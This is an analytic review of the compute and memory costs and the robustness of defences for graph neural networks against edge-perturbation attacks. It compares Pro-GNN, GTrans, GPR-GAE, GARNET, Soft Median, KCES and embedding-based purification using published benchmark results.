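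GTrans also has to repeat this work for every test graph. On Photo's eight test graphs, the repairs took 4.9 seconds in total, about half as long as training the GNN. After about 17 such graphs, the repairs would have taken longer than the training. GTrans was still much faster than SR-GNN, which retrains on the original data together with each test graph and took 83.5 seconds for the same eight graphs.

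### GPR-GAE is linear in the edges but expensive per edge

GPR-GAE scores every edge of the graph up to five times. Lee and Park report that this purification takes computation of order K·E·Z², where K is how many steps along the edges the longest filter reaches, E is the number of edges, and Z is the length of the node and edge descriptions. In their experiments, K was 7, the node descriptions had 128 numbers per filter, and the edge descriptions had 512.

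Computing the node descriptions takes K rounds of message passing, or about K·E·Z multiplications. The filters can share these rounds because they differ only in the coefficients they use to combine the results. On ogbn-arxiv, the seven rounds together take about 2 billion multiplications.

The edges cost far more. With eight filters, the two nodes of an edge supply 2,048 numbers. GPR-GAE multiplies them by a table of weights to produce the 512 numbers that describe the edge. Since it scores every edge in both directions, one edge takes

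2 × 2,048 × 512 ≈ 2.1 million

multiplications per purification step. For the 1.16 million edges of ogbn-arxiv, that is about 2.4 trillion, over a thousand times the cost of the node descriptions. Five steps take about 12 trillion.

GPR-GAE's computation grows only with the number of edges, but it is still heavy on a small graph. On Cora, five purification steps take about 55 billion multiplications, more than three times N³, so GPR-GAE may be no faster than one SVD. On ogbn-arxiv, N³ is about 400 times the number of multiplications in all five steps. The advantage of working only on existing edges therefore appears as the graph grows, and an experiment on Cora may not show it at all.

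Memory is easier to control because the purifier can score the edges in batches. If GPR-GAE handled all of ogbn-arxiv's edges at once, the 2,048 input numbers for every edge in both directions would take 19 GB, and the edge descriptions another 4.7 GB. Lee and Park report that with batches, a 24 GB card is enough for both training and purification. Batching does not change each edge's score.

GPR-GAE trains for 2,000 epochs. On small graphs, it scores 2.5 edges per epoch for every edge in the clean graph, because it adds 1.5 random false edges for each genuine one. On ogbn-arxiv, Lee and Park used only 1% of the edges per epoch, so the whole training scores about 50 edges for every edge in the graph, while purifying the graph once scores up to five. Including the gradients, training then takes about as much computation as 30 purifications, not counting the checks on validation data. Lee and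 Park run these checks after every epoch on ten sets of edges, and on small graphs the checks probably take more time than the training steps.

### When does the user have to pay?

A defence that takes an hour to train may suit a company that will use it for a year, but a repair that takes a minute may be too slow for a payment system that must respond immediately. The table separates the work of preparing each method from the work that must be repeated when the graph changes.

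| Method | Preparation | Each new or changed graph | Main demand on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN without defence | Training passes of order E | One pass of order E | Node representations |
| GCN-SVD | None beyond the GCN | A new SVD and dense message passing | One dense N × N matrix |
| Pro-GNN | None | Complete training, with an SVD of order N³ at each structure update | Several dense N × N matrices |
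| GOOD-AT | Up to 20 attacks, with steps of order N² | 20 small networks applied to every edge | Dense N × N matrices in training only |
| GTrans | None beyond the GCN | 5 to 50 gradient steps of order E | Node representations and their gradients |
| GPR-GAE | 2,000 epochs on sampled edges | Up to five passes of order K·E·Z² | Edge descriptions, in batches |

Pro-GNN repairs the graph during training, so it has no separate preparation step. The learned matrix S has one row and one column for each node in the attacked graph. If someone adds a node, such as a new paper in a citation graph, S has no entries for it, and the method as published can't compute them without another training run. A fixed graph needs only one training run, and predictions afterwards take the same computation as those of any GCN that uses S. For a shop that adds customers every hour, Pro-GNN would be impractical even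 if the graph were small enough for its matrices to fit in memory.

GOOD-AT takes a lot of computation to train, but it can then clean many graphs of the same kind with little extra computation. GTrans needs no preparation beyond an ordinary GNN, which suits a user with only a few graphs to classify.

### Who says these defences cost too much?

Much of the criticism comes from researchers who propose a faster method. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, Ai, Zhu and colleagues say that robust GNNs in general have high computational complexity and too many extra settings. They propose two training strategies that keep the ordinary GCN and add one setting. In *KCES*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025) say that Pro-GNN's iterative optimisation increases its running time and limits its scalability, and they propose a filter that needs no training. Lee and Park,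 who propose GPR-GAE, make a similar point about GOOD-AT, the main competing method.

Mujkanovic and colleagues write that most defences do not scale well, and they limited their main experiments to two small graphs partly for that reason. They had less to gain from saying so, since their paper proposes no new defence, although three of them had helped design the soft-median defence they tested.

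Ai and colleagues support their criticism with measurements on Cora, where a plain GCN trained about 8.6 times as fast per epoch as Pro-GNN. They give speeds in epochs per millisecond, which would mean that an epoch of Pro-GNN took less than five milliseconds. That seems too fast for an SVD of this size, so only the ratio is useful, and even that may be too low. SimP-GCN and STABLE were slower than Pro-GNN. The GCN was 15 times as fast as SimP-GCN, which compares the features of all pairs of nodes, and 18 times as fast as STABLE. EvenNet, which ignores neighbours at odd distances, ran at a little under half the GCN's speed.

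Timings on one small graph don't show whether a method is slower by a constant factor or falls further behind as the graph grows. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that EvenNet's running time rises in proportion to the numbers of nodes and edges, so on a large graph it should still take about twice as long as a GCN. If Pro-GNN's time per epoch rose with N³, where N is the number of nodes, and the GCN's with the number of edges, Pro-GNN would go from taking 8.6 times as long as the GCN on Cora to roughly 500 times as long on Pubmed and 12,000 times as long on ogbn-arxiv.

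The speed per epoch also doesn't reflect how many epochs a method needs or how many settings the user has to try. Ai and colleagues count the extra settings separately and find at least two for every robust GNN in their comparison. Tuning them is a serious burden when a method needs a lot of compute, because each trial requires another run.

KCES, a filter that Jia and colleagues present as efficient, has the same problem. It scores an edge by removing it and measuring how a formula for the expected error changes. The formula contains the inverse of a dense N × N matrix, and the published algorithm recomputes and inverts this matrix for every edge. On Cora, that means 5,069 inversions of order N³, compared with at most 1,500 SVDs for Pro-GNN. One SVD takes several times as much computation as one inversion, so the two totals may be similar.

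A careful implementation could run much faster by updating the old inverse instead of recomputing it. Removing an edge changes only the matrix rows that belong to its two nodes and their neighbours, so each update could take closer to N² operations. But the matrix would still need 115 GB for ogbn-arxiv, so a defence can be training-free and still be unable to handle a large graph.

### Which methods does the charge fit?

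Pro-GNN is the clearest case of a defence that scales poorly because of its design. It needs a dense matrix because it learns a strength for every possible link, and it needs repeated SVDs because it uses the nuclear norm. Better code could make it faster, but removing the dense matrix or the SVDs would mean changing the method. The nuclear norm may not be worth the computation against an informed attacker, since Mujkanovic and colleagues could ignore it when planning their attacks without weakening them.

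The poor scaling of GCN-SVD and GOOD-AT comes more from their published versions than from the underlying ideas. Low-rank filtering can be done without writing out the full matrix, and a detector can learn from an attack that never considers all pairs of nodes at once. These changes might affect how well the defences work, so the published results on small graphs may not carry over.

GTrans and GPR-GAE both run on ogbn-arxiv with a single graphics card, but they still need a lot of computation. GTrans needs many passes through the GNN for each repair, and GPR-GAE needs millions of multiplications for each edge. A user can estimate the repair time from a trial on a smaller graph. If the number of edges doubles and the average number of neighbours stays the same, the time should roughly double.

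## What makes a defence cheaper, and what does it give up?

Defences that need less computation avoid examining every pair of nodes. They search a random sample of pairs, keep a few components of the adjacency matrix, score only the existing edges, or leave the edges alone and change how a node combines its neighbours. On Pubmed, KCES cleaned the graph and trained a GCN in 6.4 seconds, while Pro-GNN took over two hours for the same number of training epochs. GARNET and the Soft Median run on graphs with millions of nodes. But some of these methods can't restore missing links, others rely on approximations, and few have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work.

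### Searching a random sample of pairs

ogbn-arxiv has about 14 billion pairs of nodes, and any of them could be a useful edge to add or delete. PRBCD, the attack by Geisler and colleagues, searches them without storing a number for each. It works on a random block of b pairs:

1. Draw b pairs at random and give each a flip value of zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these values only, then project them back into the budget.
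3. Discard the pairs whose value is still zero and draw new ones in their place. If more than half of the values are above zero, discard the lowest half.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and fine-tune the remaining values.
5. Treat the values as probabilities and draw whole edge changes at random.

Apart from what the GNN itself needs, memory now grows with the block size b instead of N². On ogbn-arxiv, Geisler and colleagues tried blocks of up to 10 million pairs, or 0.07% of all node pairs.

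Sampling did not weaken the attack on a small graph. With 10% of Cora ML's edges changed, an undefended GCN scored 64.5% under PRBCD, which samples node pairs, and 66.2% under ordinary PGD, which considers all of them. The block size matters more on larger graphs, although extra rounds can make up for a small block. An attacker can miss most of the harmful pairs and still succeed because there are far more of them than the budget allows it to change.

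The attack also needed a better objective. Cross entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps rising when a wrong prediction becomes more confident. On large graphs with small budgets, Geisler and colleagues often saw this loss increase while accuracy stayed the same, because the attack was spending its edges on nodes that the GNN already misclassified. They replaced it with

tanh( highest score of a wrong class − score of the true class )

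This function is nearly flat for predictions that are confidently right or wrong, so the attack concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary. The change could double the strength of an attack. A defence that looks robust on a large graph may therefore have been tested only against a poorly targeted attack.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues rejected block sampling for GTrans because it takes too many steps. Geisler and colleagues ran PRBCD for 500 steps on ogbn-arxiv, which would take two to four minutes at GTrans's speed. An attacker needs to run this search only once, but GTrans would have to repeat it for every new graph.

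Sampling would also rarely find the edges an attacker had deleted. In the GTrans experiment with 20% of the edges changed, about 300 genuine links were missing from ogbn-arxiv. A random block of 10 million pairs would contain one of them about once in five draws. The search could still add other useful links, since many unlinked papers share a subject, but without reliable labels it could also add harmful ones.

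Defenders can make better use of PRBCD as a source of training examples, both for GOOD-AT's detectors and for adversarial training on larger graphs.

### Giving outlying neighbours less weight

The Soft Median is the smooth median that Geisler and colleagues introduced together with PRBCD. If a node and its neighbours have the representations x₁, …, xₙ, each a row of d numbers, the output is

Σᵥ sᵥxᵥ, with s = softmax( −c / (T√d) ) and cᵥ = ‖x̄ − xᵥ‖

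Here x̄ is the median, taken separately for each of the d numbers, and cᵥ is the distance of xᵥ from it. The temperature T controls how sharply the weight falls with distance.

In the physics paper example, the four values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.8, and their median is 0.15. With T = 0.2, the weights are 0.38, 0.23, 0.38 and 0.004. The output is 0.18, close to the 0.20 it would be without the false edge. With T = 5, the false neighbour keeps a weight of 0.22, the output is −0.02, and the attack succeeds. A very high temperature gives the ordinary average, while a very low one selects only the neighbour closest to the median. Geisler and colleagues chose T by trying several values.

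They also proved that an attacker must control at least half of the inputs to move the output arbitrarily far, whereas one input is enough with an ordinary average. The guarantee covers only unlimited shifts, though, and a small shift can be enough to change a node's class. A paper with three citations also has only four genuine inputs, counting itself, so an attacker can reach half by adding four false edges.

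Geisler and colleagues combined the Soft Median with graph diffusion (GDC), which links each node to the nodes that a random walk starting there visits most often. A node with three citations can then have dozens of weighted neighbours, so a few false ones no longer form a majority. The defence they tested therefore does alter the graph, but it applies a fixed rule and does not search for false edges.

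The Soft Median adds little computation. It measures one distance per neighbour, so a node with 64 neighbours needs 64 distances. The same group's earlier Soft Medoid compared every pair of neighbours, which takes 2,016 distances for the same node. Memory can still be a problem on ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million products with links between those that customers buy together. A plain three-layer GCN needed about 30 GB on this graph, and Geisler and colleagues had to use a smaller hidden layer with the Soft Median to fit the network on a 32 GB card.

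The model used for still larger graphs was PPRGo, a GNN that gathers information in one step from the nodes with the highest random-walk scores. The table shows accuracy on Cora ML under PRBCD attacks computed against an undefended GCN.

| Model | No attack | 10% of edges changed |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 64.5% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| GCN-SVD | 78.1% | 72.4% |
| Soft Median with GDC | 82.4% | 75.2% |
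| PPRGo | 82.6% | 70.0% |
| Soft Median with PPRGo | 82.1% | 77.0% |

PPRGo is more robust than a GCN even without the Soft Median, so that defence accounts for seven points of the 12.5-point difference between the first and last rows.

The largest test used Papers100M, a citation graph with 111 million nodes. When the attacker could change a quarter as many links as the target node had neighbours, the attack succeeded on about 90% of targets without the Soft Median and 30% with it. On ogbn-products, where the attacker could change half as many links as the target had neighbours, the Soft Median reduced the success rate from 90% to 1%. The attacks took the Soft Median into account by computing gradients through the defended network, and they ran on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory.

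### Turning a few components into a sparse graph

*GARNET* starts from nearly the same components as GCN-SVD but turns them into a sparse graph instead of a dense matrix:

1. Compute the r strongest components of the rescaled adjacency matrix by repeatedly multiplying it by columns of numbers. The paper sets r to about ten times the number of classes, which gives 50 for small graphs and 500 for ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products.
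2. Describe each node by r numbers, one for its position in each component, scaled by the square root of that component's strength.
3. Link each node to the k nodes with the most similar descriptions, usually 50.
4. Remove the links whose two nodes are still too far apart.
5. Train a GNN on the resulting graph.

If the strongest components have positive eigenvalues, multiplying two nodes' descriptions gives exactly the rank-r approximation's entry for that pair. Step 3 therefore finds the important entries of the dense matrix without writing out the others. An approximate search finds the nearest neighbours in time proportional to N log N. For ogbn-arxiv, the descriptions take 339 MB, while the dense matrix would take 115 GB.

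The paper supports step 3 with a theorem that limits the sum of squared distances between linked nodes' descriptions to 0.25r. However, the proof applies an identity for the ordinary graph Laplacian to a rescaled version. If every node has d neighbours, the limit should be d times higher, so on densely linked graphs the guarantee is weaker than it seems.

GARNET discards all the original edges and draws new ones, so it can restore links that an attacker has deleted, but it also adds links that never existed. For five random nodes of Cora under Metattack, the new graph kept 94% of the nodes that had been within two steps of them before the attack. Only 65% of the nodes within two steps in the new graph had been that close originally. Such a graph may work well for predicting papers' subjects, but it can't reliably show whether one particular paper cites another.

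The next table compares accuracy on small graphs. Metattack changed 20% of the edges, and Nettack made five changes per target.

| Test | GCN | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | GARNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Metattack | 56.3% | 62.4% | 72.3% | 73.9% |
| Cora, Nettack | 55.7% | 60.3% | 65.4% | 67.0% |
| Pubmed, Metattack | 77.2% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 66.7% | 79.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

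GARNET matched or slightly beat Pro-GNN except under Nettack on Pubmed, where it led by 14 points. On the clean Cora graph used for the Metattack test, it scored 1.7 points lower than the plain GCN. GARNET doesn't assume that linked nodes are similar. On Squirrel, a graph where linked nodes usually belong to different classes, an undefended GPRGNN scored 35.2% under Metattack. GARNET raised this to 42.0%, while Pro-GNN lowered it to 29.4%.

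GARNET reports a speed-up of up to 14.7 times over earlier defences on small graphs such as Cora and Squirrel. On Pubmed, ten runs of the original Pro-GNN would have taken an estimated 30 days, so the experiments used a version with a partial SVD. GARNET took 40 minutes on ogbn-arxiv and four hours on ogbn-products, including GNN training. GNNGuard, which needs no SVD, took more than two hours and 11 hours respectively.

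The attack on these large graphs was GR-BCD, a greedy variant of PRBCD that needs less memory because it immediately flips the node pairs with the largest gradients in each block.

| Model | ogbn-arxiv, no attack | 25% changed | 50% changed | ogbn-products, no attack | 25% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.7% | 45.2% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| GNNGuard | 68.8% | 47.5% | 41.2% | 74.8% | 66.8% | 63.2% |
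| GCN-Jaccard | 67.8% | 46.3% | 40.8% | 73.0% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Soft Median with GDC | 69.8% | 45.3% | 40.1% | 66.3% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| GARNET | 69.9% | 61.3% | 60.9% | 76.1% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

GARNET lost one point on ogbn-products even when the attacker changed half the edges. The Soft Median was no better than a plain GCN on ogbn-arxiv and worse on ogbn-products.

This conflicts with the results of Geisler and colleagues, who found the Soft Median among the most robust models on graphs of every size. They trained their models on clean graphs, whereas GARNET is meant for graphs that an attacker has changed before training. The temperature may also have mattered. The GARNET experiments followed a recommendation by Geisler and colleagues and used T = 5, which gave almost no protection in the one-number example. That example is only weak evidence, since real representations have many dimensions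 and a different scale. There is good evidence that the Soft Median resists attacks on single nodes in very large graphs, but its value against attacks on a whole large graph is uncertain.

The main doubt about GARNET is that, like GCN-SVD, it relies on the strongest components. To test it against an informed attacker, the GARNET paper used LowBlow, the attack designed to alter these components, and changed 20% of Cora's edges. GARNET scored 77.7%, an undefended GPRGNN 74.8%, Pro-GNN 69.9% and GCN-SVD 26.0%. The nearest-neighbour step evidently makes GARNET much less fragile than GCN-SVD.

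But LowBlow was not designed for GARNET. The paper used it because GARNET's nearest-neighbour step has no gradient, which makes a direct attack difficult. An attacker could replace that step with a smooth approximation, or start from the adaptive attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues used to defeat GCN-SVD.

### Scoring every edge once

KCES scores each existing edge and deletes the highest-scoring ones before training. The score comes from a theory of very wide two-layer networks that uses the similarities between inputs to predict how hard a set of labels is to learn.

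KCES first averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, as a GCN layer does, and scales the result to length one. If t is the cosine similarity of nodes i and j after this step, their entry in the kernel matrix H is

Hᵢⱼ = t · (π − arccos t) / 2π

The graph kernel complexity is then

GKC = 2yᵀH⁻¹y / N

where y contains a number for each node's class. Most classes are unknown, so KCES sorts the nodes into groups with a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, and uses the groups in their place. An edge's score is the absolute change in GKC when KCES removes that edge.

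To illustrate what the score measures, suppose a graph has two nodes whose similarity is 0.8 with an edge between them and 0.2 without it, and y is 1 or −1 depending on the class.

| | GKC with the edge | GKC without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes of different classes | 10.99 | 4.51 | 6.48 |
| Nodes of the same class | 2.44 | 3.59 | 1.15 |

An edge between classes greatly raises the complexity because it makes two nodes that the network has to tell apart look alike, while an edge within a class lowers it. The score doesn't distinguish between raising and lowering the complexity, so a genuine edge can also score highly if the graph depends on it.

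The theory doesn't resolve this problem, because its bound on the error after deleting an edge is loosest for the edges that KCES deletes. The bound is √GKC plus the square root of the edge's score, plus a small term, and KCES deletes the highest-scoring edges. The support for the rule comes from experiments on Cora and Pubmed under Metattack, where deleting the highest-scoring edges maintained or improved accuracy, deleting random edges did worse, and deleting the lowest-scoring edges did worst.

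*Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid the full inversion that the 2025 version by Jia and colleagues performs for every edge. The method computes each edge's score on a small subgraph of L nodes around it, and updates the previous inverse instead of calculating a new one.

With F features per node, this takes about L²F operations per edge. If L is 100, an edge in Pubmed takes about 5 million operations, while inverting the full matrix once would take trillions. But the score is based only on the edge's surroundings, whereas the theoretical bound concerns the whole graph.

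Jia and colleagues timed the complete process on Pubmed, including preprocessing and 200 epochs of training:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.3 s | 1.5 GB |
| GCN-Jaccard | 3.5 s | 1.5 GB |
| KCES | 6.4 s | 1.5 GB |
| GCN-SVD | 6.6 s | 6.3 GB |
| GPR-GAE | 24.6 s | 3.5 GB |
| GNNGuard | 415 s | 9.7 GB |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340 s | 17.5 GB |

With the shortcut, KCES added only four seconds to the GCN's time, and Pro-GNN took over 1,100 times as long. The user has to tune the share of edges to delete, but can reuse the same scores for every trial, so testing nine shares on Pubmed would take about 25 seconds.

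The accuracies below are for Metattack with 25% of the edges changed.

| Graph | GCN | Pro-GNN | GCN-Jaccard | KCES | KCES, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 53.1% | 63.4% | 75.3% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Citeseer | 57.6% | 66.3% | 70.1% | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| Pubmed | 46.1% | 72.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Polblogs | 63.1% | 65.2% | – | 82.7% | 96.0% |

KCES beat Pro-GNN on all four graphs, but the margins are hard to interpret. Pro-GNN scored 86.8% on Pubmed in the original 2020 tests, almost 15 points more than in this comparison. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues varied the number of clusters under the same attack on Cora, and KCES scored between 79.9% and 81.3%, two or three points below its score in the table.

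Some of the gain may also come from removing edges, whether or not they are adversarial. In one experiment with the 2025 version, Jia and colleagues deleted 75% of Pubmed's edges, and a network that uses only the papers' words scores about 84% on that dataset. The effect is clearer on Flickr, a social network of 7,575 users, where KCES raised accuracy from 56.2% to 76.3% without any attack. Many of Flickr's genuine links seem to lower a GCN's accuracy, so good results under attack on that graph are weak evidence that KCES recognises adversarial edges.

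KCES's accuracy on ogbn-arxiv fell from 69.3% to 58.6% when PRBCD changed 10% of the edges, whereas on Cora it lost only a point under a heavier attack. This may be because clusters are a poor substitute for 40 related subjects when each paper has only 128 features. GTrans scored 65.2% on ogbn-arxiv at the same attack rate, but in an evasion test, where its GCN had trained on the clean graph and known labels guided the repair.

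All the attacks in these comparisons were general ones that don't use the KCES score. An informed attacker could calculate the score and avoid edges that raise it too much. KCES also can't restore deleted edges. Jia and colleagues found only limited gains from it when the attacker changed the features.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

GCN-Jaccard is fast, but it compares papers by their shared words, which are a crude guide to a paper's subject. A language model can instead turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A filter can then delete edges between nodes whose embeddings are too far apart.

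Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, propose a purification method that uses such embeddings. They report that it substantially improved robustness and sometimes made a model more accurate than it was on the clean graph.

Embeddings helped even without purification. Ma and colleagues combined eight ways of producing embeddings with three types of GNN, and tested the 24 models against six attacks on edges and three on texts. The models lost less accuracy than a baseline with simple word features, especially under heavy attacks.

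A language model's training data may include the papers in Cora, and perhaps their subject labels, which would inflate these results. Ma and colleagues therefore included a newer citation graph, released after many of the language models. They found no systematic connection between such leakage and the gain in robustness.

Almost all the computation goes into producing the embeddings. A language model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The estimates below are for abstracts of 200 tokens and a graphics card that performs 50 trillion multiplications per second.

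| Step for ogbn-arxiv | Multiplications | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Embed all texts, 7 billion parameters | 240,000 trillion | 80 minutes |
| Embed all texts, 110 million parameters | 3,700 trillion | just over a minute |
| Compare the embeddings along every edge, 4,096 numbers each | 0.005 trillion | well under a second |

The larger model would need about 20,000 times as many multiplications as GPR-GAE needs to purify the graph. But the work grows with the number of texts rather than the number of pairs, and the user can store the embeddings. For ogbn-arxiv, storing 4,096 numbers per paper takes 2.8 GB. Adding a paper requires only one new embedding, so the method suits a graph that grows steadily.

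The method needs informative text, which many payment networks lack, and attackers can alter that text as well as the edges. Ma and colleagues found that attacking both did more harm than attacking either alone. Their attacker could see the graph and the texts but did not know the model. Someone who knew which language model the filter used could compute the same embeddings and choose false edges that pass. Attackers have already defeated a cosine-similarity filter on ogbn-arxiv in this way. Better embeddings should leave them fewer harmful edges to choose from, but only an adaptive test could show whether enough remain for an attack to succeed.

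### The designs side by side

The table includes Pro-GNN, GTrans and GPR-GAE for comparison. The last column shows whether researchers have tested each defence against an attack that takes it into account.

| Method | What it stores | Main cost | Largest graph tested | Adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-GNN | Several dense N × N matrices | A full SVD at every structure update | Pubmed, 19,717 nodes | Yes, and most of its lead disappeared |
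| GTrans | One value per edge and per feature of each node | 5 to 50 gradient steps for each graph | ogbn-arxiv, 169,343 nodes | No |
| GPR-GAE | Edge descriptions, in batches | Up to five rounds of scoring all edges | ogbn-arxiv, 169,343 nodes | Yes on Cora, no on ogbn-arxiv |
| PRBCD's block search | One value per sampled pair | Hundreds of gradient steps | Papers100M, 111 million nodes | Not applicable, as it is an attack |
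| Soft Median | The neighbours' representations | A median for every node | Papers100M, 111 million nodes | Yes, and it kept an advantage in some settings |
| GARNET | r numbers per node and a new sparse graph | r components and a nearest-neighbour search | ogbn-products, 2.4 million nodes | Partly, with LowBlow on Cora |
| KCES, with the shortcut | Node features and a small matrix for each edge's surroundings | One score per edge | ogbn-arxiv, 169,343 nodes | No |
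| Embedding-based purification | One embedding per node | Running a language model on every text | Text version of ogbn-products | No |
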